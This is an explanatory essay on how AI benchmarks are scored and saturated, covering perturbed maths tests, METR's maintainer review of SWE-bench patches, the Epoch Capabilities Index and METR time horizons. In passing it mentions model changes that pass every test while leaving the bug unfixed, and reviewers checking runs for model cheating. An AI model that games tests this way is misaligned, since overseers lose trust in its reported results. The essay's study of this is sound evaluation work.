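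They had tested their claim about new names and numbers by comparing the average over the 50 versions with the score on the original questions, treating the original score as exact. But that score comes from only 100 questions, so chance alone could easily move it by 3 points. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, argued for a test that allows for chance in both scores, and with that test the drops were no longer significant. For example, if both of Phi-3.5-mini's scores are samples of 100 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, and the model's drop was 5.9 points.

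Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but they dispute the assumptions. In their favor, 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Contamination could produce that pattern, but so could slightly harder arithmetic, because more of the new versions had three-digit answers. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, since both sets come from the same 100 problems. The published results also seem to contain copying errors. Gemma 7B and its chat version differ by 17 points on the original questions but have the same average, 25.6%, on the new ones.

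The objection doesn't apply to the result on irrelevant details, because GPT-4o's drop of 32 points is far too large to be luck. But the correct answers to some of those questions are debatable. In one, a customer buys 10 loaves and 10 muffins and plans to donate some of each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost. Two OpenAI models left out the donated items. That is a mistake according to the answer key, but a careful person might do the same. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so part of the drop may come from a reasonable reading of the question.

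These models date from 2024, and the strongest were already much less fragile. Adding two more conditions halved Phi-3.5-mini's score but lowered o1-preview's by only 2 points. The set of easy prompts that Kelly and colleagues published in 2026 gives a rough idea of how more recent models perform. If the top five models made mistakes independently on each prompt, they would get all four prompts in a family right 85% to 92% of the time, close to the actual 80.5% to 92.4%. Scattered mistakes can therefore explain most of the lower score on families, without any special weakness to rewording.

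### Simple questions that strong models miss

The best models still get some easy questions wrong. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got one GSM8K question wrong. The question is somewhat misleading, probably by accident, and people get it wrong too. Some models also recommend walking to a nearby carwash to get a car cleaned, even though the car has to be there.

SimpleBench is a set of basic questions meant to expose failures like these. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in an early table of results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview later reached 76.4%. The human score is only approximate because so few people were tested, but models have clearly closed most of the gap.

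Epoch AI compares the remaining mistakes to human cognitive biases and reports that they are getting harder to find. It suspects that they matter little in practice, because a system working on a longer task could notice and correct them. That is plausible but untested. A single such mistake refutes the claim that a model never makes elementary mistakes, but it is very weak evidence of how often the model makes them.

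### Passing tests and doing usable work

A model can have the ability a benchmark measures and still produce work that nobody wants to use. SWE-bench Verified is good for checking this because its problems come from real software projects whose maintainers can judge the results. As Epoch AI explains, the grader runs tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. These tests don't check whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions.

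METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the changes had passed the automated tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change, without knowing who or what had written it. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years earlier.

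The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the automated test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the automated tests.

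The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human fixes. The true acceptance rate for such fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, which would still leave a large gap of very roughly 18 to 30 points. METR found a similar result when it counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, even though they passed every test. The mix varied by model. Claude 4 Opus had hardly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures involved only code quality.

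METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. Each had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without the usual automatic checks, though METR's instruction to overlook missing tests favored the models. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than the benchmark score, by about 10 points a year. When it included only the models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4 points and was not statistically significant.

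This gap may help explain why METR found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools. At the time, the best models could solve about half of SWE-bench Verified. The newest model in the maintainers' review dates from September 2025, so the review provides no direct evidence about the models of 2026. According to AI Beat (2026), the company Cognition has since worked with more than 20 maintainers on FrontierCode, a benchmark that scores changes by whether a maintainer would accept them.

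The gap can look even wider in other professions. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed only 10.8% of its attempts. But an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. A system that met 90% of them every time would score zero, although its drafts might save an accountant a lot of work. Surge AI also designed and ran the test, so independent results would be more convincing.

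### Evidence of mastery

Several feared kinds of score inflation turned out to be small. GPT-4o earned its GSM1k score on unpublished problems, and models reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-1 on hidden puzzles. According to Epoch AI, the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Mastery is by far the best explanation of the near-perfect scores in school arithmetic, even if models still struggle with a few odd questions.

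The most direct evidence against contamination is an equal score on new questions of the same difficulty. The new set has to be large. For a model that scores 95%, a comparison between two sets of 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so a score inflated by 5 points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,200 questions in each set, the standard error is 0.9 points.

New questions are much less useful against shortcuts, because questions written in the same way will probably contain the same giveaways. If crowdworkers wrote a thousand more SNLI hypotheses, a classifier that looks for "not" would do as well on them as on the old ones. Researchers can detect such shortcuts by removing information that the answer depends on. If a model still scores well above chance, the questions give away their answers. To find out whether a particular model uses a shortcut, researchers need cases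 like those in HANS, where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

This evidence is missing for SWE-bench Verified. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, reports a top score of 95.0% (475 of 500 problems) for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 82 problems, which leaves about 418, so the model must have passed at least about 57 of the faulty ones. Many of those may have been solvable, or the model may have memorized the original fixes. Testing it on new problems from the same projects would help show which explanation is right, but maintainers would still have to review its changes to find out how many are usable.

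## How progress is measured after a test is saturated

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and later models could add only a few points because of the test's faulty questions. But they kept improving, as shown by large gains over the same years on tests that were not yet saturated and on scales that combine many tests. These methods usually cost more than running a fixed set of questions, and many of them make it harder to compare new models with older ones.

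### Harder versions of old tests

The simplest remedy is a harder test of the same kind. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) removed the trivial and faulty questions from MMLU, added more questions that require reasoning, and increased the options per question from four to ten. The new test has over 12,000 questions in 14 fields, according to *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026).

With ten answer options instead of four, pure guessing scores 10% instead of 25%, which slightly widens the gaps between models' scores. Suppose two models know the answers to 80% and 90% of the questions and guess the rest. With four options they score 85% and 92.5%, and with ten they score 82% and 91%, so the gap grows from 7.5 points to 9. Removing easy questions can widen the gap much more. If both models get the same half of a test right, dropping that half doubles the gap.

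Scores on a harder test can also depend less on how the prompt is worded. Across 24 styles of prompt, scores varied by 4 to 5 points on MMLU but only 2 on MMLU-Pro, so a 3-point lead on the newer test is less likely to come from the choice of prompt. Writing out the reasoning before answering also helped models on MMLU-Pro, unlike on MMLU, so the newer test measures a somewhat different mix of abilities.

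The extra room for improvement on MMLU-Pro lasted about two years. By April 2026 the top models had clustered above 89%, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Updates Frontier Benchmarks After Latest Model Releases* (2026). *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* describes another variant, MMLU-Robust, which adds more plausible wrong options to the MMLU-Pro questions. This takes little work because nobody has to write new questions, but each added option increases the risk that one of the "wrong" answers is arguably correct.

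Scores on a replacement test also can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. Someone who compared GPT-4's 86% on MMLU with the 89% that models reached three years later on the harder MMLU-Pro would wrongly conclude that models had barely improved.

### Tests with new questions

Regularly replacing a test's questions, as LiveBench's creators do, guards against contamination but makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose last year's best model scored 75% on last year's questions and this year's scores 79% on this year's. If the new questions lower every model's score by 5 points, the real gain is 9 points rather than 4. The testers could measure this by running the old model on the new questions, but that costs money every time and is impossible once a company has withdrawn the old model.

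An index made of several tests has the same problem when its makers change the tests. Globaia, a website that charts the capability of leading models, stopped using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026. The index's makers had rescored only the newest models for version 5, so it could no longer show progress since 2023.

### Joining tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked old and new tests without running every model on all of them. They gave each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The formula is the same S-shaped curve that forecasters use for accuracy:

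score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%.

Here is a small example with two tests and three models. The newest model has never taken the old test.

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Newest | Not tested | 73% | 6 |

Giving the old test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 sets the scale's starting point. A model's capability is then the log-odds of its score on this test, ln(score / (1 − score)), which is 0 for the oldest model and about 2 for the middle one.

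The two models' log-odds on the new test are about −2 and −1. The models are 2 units apart in capability but only 1 unit apart in log-odds, so the new test's slope is 0.5. The middle model has log-odds of −1, so it is 2 units below the test's difficulty, which must be 4. The newest model has log-odds of +1, so it is 2 units above that difficulty, at 6. It would score 99.8% on the old test by the formula.

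The comparison is possible because two models were scored on both tests. If the oldest model had scored 10% on the new test instead of 12%, the slope would be 0.6 and the newest model's capability would be only 5.3, even though its own scores were the same.

Ho and colleagues applied the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. No set of values fits all the scores exactly, so a program looks for values that bring the squared errors close to a minimum, which takes a few seconds. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

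The method does not use release dates or training compute. Even so, the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

### The best models from GPT-4 to late 2026

Epoch AI keeps an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with more convenient numbers. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on Ho and colleagues' scale is about 24 points. The table lists some of the record holders from the early September 2026 edition.

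| Model | Release | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

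Models gained about 36 points after GPT-4 had left little room for improvement on MMLU. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

By November 2026, Globaia's copy of the index had Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. If GPT-5 is still fixed at 150, this is a gain of 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. One high score doesn't establish a faster trend. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR report from the same month that has stronger evidence because it includes unreleased Anthropic models. METR used the ECI to estimate that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because parts of the report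 were redacted.

There is also evidence of an earlier acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, and Epoch AI later put the increase at 90%. But when Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, they still detected one 38% of the time on average. Progress on METR's separate measure, which is based on how long tasks take people, sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI also found that progress was faster mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

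The log-odds of the record score rose nearly six times as fast on FrontierMath Tier 4 as on MMLU. Even if general progress roughly doubled, that would explain only part of the difference.

### What the index leaves uncertain

The ECI can't reliably rank the best models when their scores are close. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are less than a point apart, and their uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. At 14 points a year, the difference is about three weeks of progress.

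Old scores also change when new results arrive, as in the small example. ProPakistani reported an ECI of 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by September it was 162.5. GPT-4 was at 126 in Epoch AI's September edition and at 122 in Globaia's November copy. These changes are within the stated ranges, but someone who compares scores from different editions could easily misjudge the rate of progress.

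The choice of tests also matters. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, widely used, economically valuable and not yet saturated, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark in two would double its weight without adding any questions. The formula also assumes that the maximum score on every test is 100%, which is too high if the answer key has errors. The method tends to overestimate the difficulty of a new test on which nearly every model scores close to zero.

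Developers choose which results to publish, and some train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective publication by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. Training for benchmarks is harder to correct for, and Epoch AI says there is some evidence that it inflates the scores of open-weight models more than those of other models.

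A single number also doesn't show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Gemini models often showed the opposite pattern. The index still predicts most results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 81% of the variation.

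The most basic objection is that the index's units may not be equal. According to Epoch AI, going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense, so claims that progress is exponential or slowing down have no firm basis. One could stretch the upper part of the scale and change the curve assumed in the formula to match. The models would stay in the same order and the formula would fit their scores just as well, but steady progress would look like acceleration. The index is therefore good evidence that newer models are better, but weaker evidence that they are improving twice as fast.

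### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret, the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as each task's length. Each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The method resembles the ECI's, except that METR measures difficulty by timing people instead of comparing models.

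GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure is based on how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster when they succeed. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it didn't have an even chance on every task of that length.

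The professionals also started without knowing the code or the project. METR compares them to new hires and says that someone already familiar with the work would probably be faster. If a regular employee needed half the time, a model's two-hour horizon would correspond to about one hour of that employee's work.

### The 16-hour limit

A time horizon has no maximum score, but METR can only measure it directly up to the length of its longest tasks. When a model completes nearly all of the tasks, METR has to extrapolate to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to 50%.

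In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated to take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new set, because the old and new figures were not directly comparable. In February, METR reported that even the expanded set was nearly saturated. On May 8, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

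Little evidence remains for tasks that take longer than 16 hours. If a model always completes about half of 31 tasks and never completes the others, the standard error of its success rate is 9 percentage points. Only some of the 31 tasks are that long, so the standard error for those is larger.

Longer tasks are expensive to add. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work and cost $640,000 at a hypothetical $200 an hour, or more if some attempts failed. Even with the existing tasks, testing a model took METR at least one to two weeks, partly because reviewers had to check whether the model had cheated in any of its runs.

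The two measures are related, so the ECI could in principle extend the record past 16 hours. Ho and colleagues found that capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly twice the time horizon. At that rate, the 24-point gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 would raise the horizon from 2 hours and 17 minutes to more than 60 hours.

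Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to this kind of extrapolation. He points to data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, which suggest much shorter horizons on real research work. The horizon inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. However, the tasks differ, because METR's have clear instructions and results that a program can mark, and METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat a 60-hour horizon as 60 hours of ordinary work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its tasks incorrectly.

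METR published new measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

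### Giving up part of the old recipe

Most reasoning benchmarks contain only text, take an expert a few hours at most, are easy to grade and ask for things that experts do better than models. In May 2026, Epoch AI suggested designing tests without at least one of these properties so that they take longer to saturate.

Adding pictures is probably the easiest option. Epoch AI's staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labeled the parts, and asked models to use the instruction manual to name the step in which each part was first used. The best models scored around 40%, while limited experiments suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. One person can put together a test like this in a week. But a model could answer wrongly because it misread the picture or because it reasoned badly, so the score is less useful for identifying what the model lacks.

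Testers can also make the tasks longer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience. Early results suggest that they struggle to do so. Epoch AI also proposed larger software projects, such as writing a C compiler that works as well and as efficiently as commonly used ones. Each attempt at a long task uses a lot of computation, so testers can run fewer attempts, which makes the scores less precise.

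Work that is hard to grade is closer to what people do in their jobs. Epoch AI suggests entering models' work in existing competitions and reviews, as happened at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. A model could try to win a short-story contest or publish an article in a law review. The judges already have standards and experience, but their time is expensive and they don't always agree, so scores from different panels may not be comparable.

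Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. An index built from tests that are easy to grade can therefore keep rising without showing how close a model is to doing a particular job.

The last option is to ask for something no person has managed to do. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can check a proposed solution. This is possible because checking an answer can be far easier than finding one. For example, finding the factors of a very large number may take an enormous amount of computation, while multiplying them to check the result takes almost none.

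Such problems can't already have a solution in the training data, and once written, they can be used to test many models at little cost. But suitable problems are hard to devise. A percentage score also means little, because nobody knows how hard each problem is. A model that solves none of them could be close to a solution or far from one. Epoch AI recommends treating each problem as a case study.

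Optimization tasks give more gradual results. AlgoTune measures how much a model can speed up ordinary numerical programs, and PostTrainBench measures how well it can carry out the later stages of training another model. Scores can be compared with people's best results but are not capped by them, so these tests can still show progress after models outperform people.
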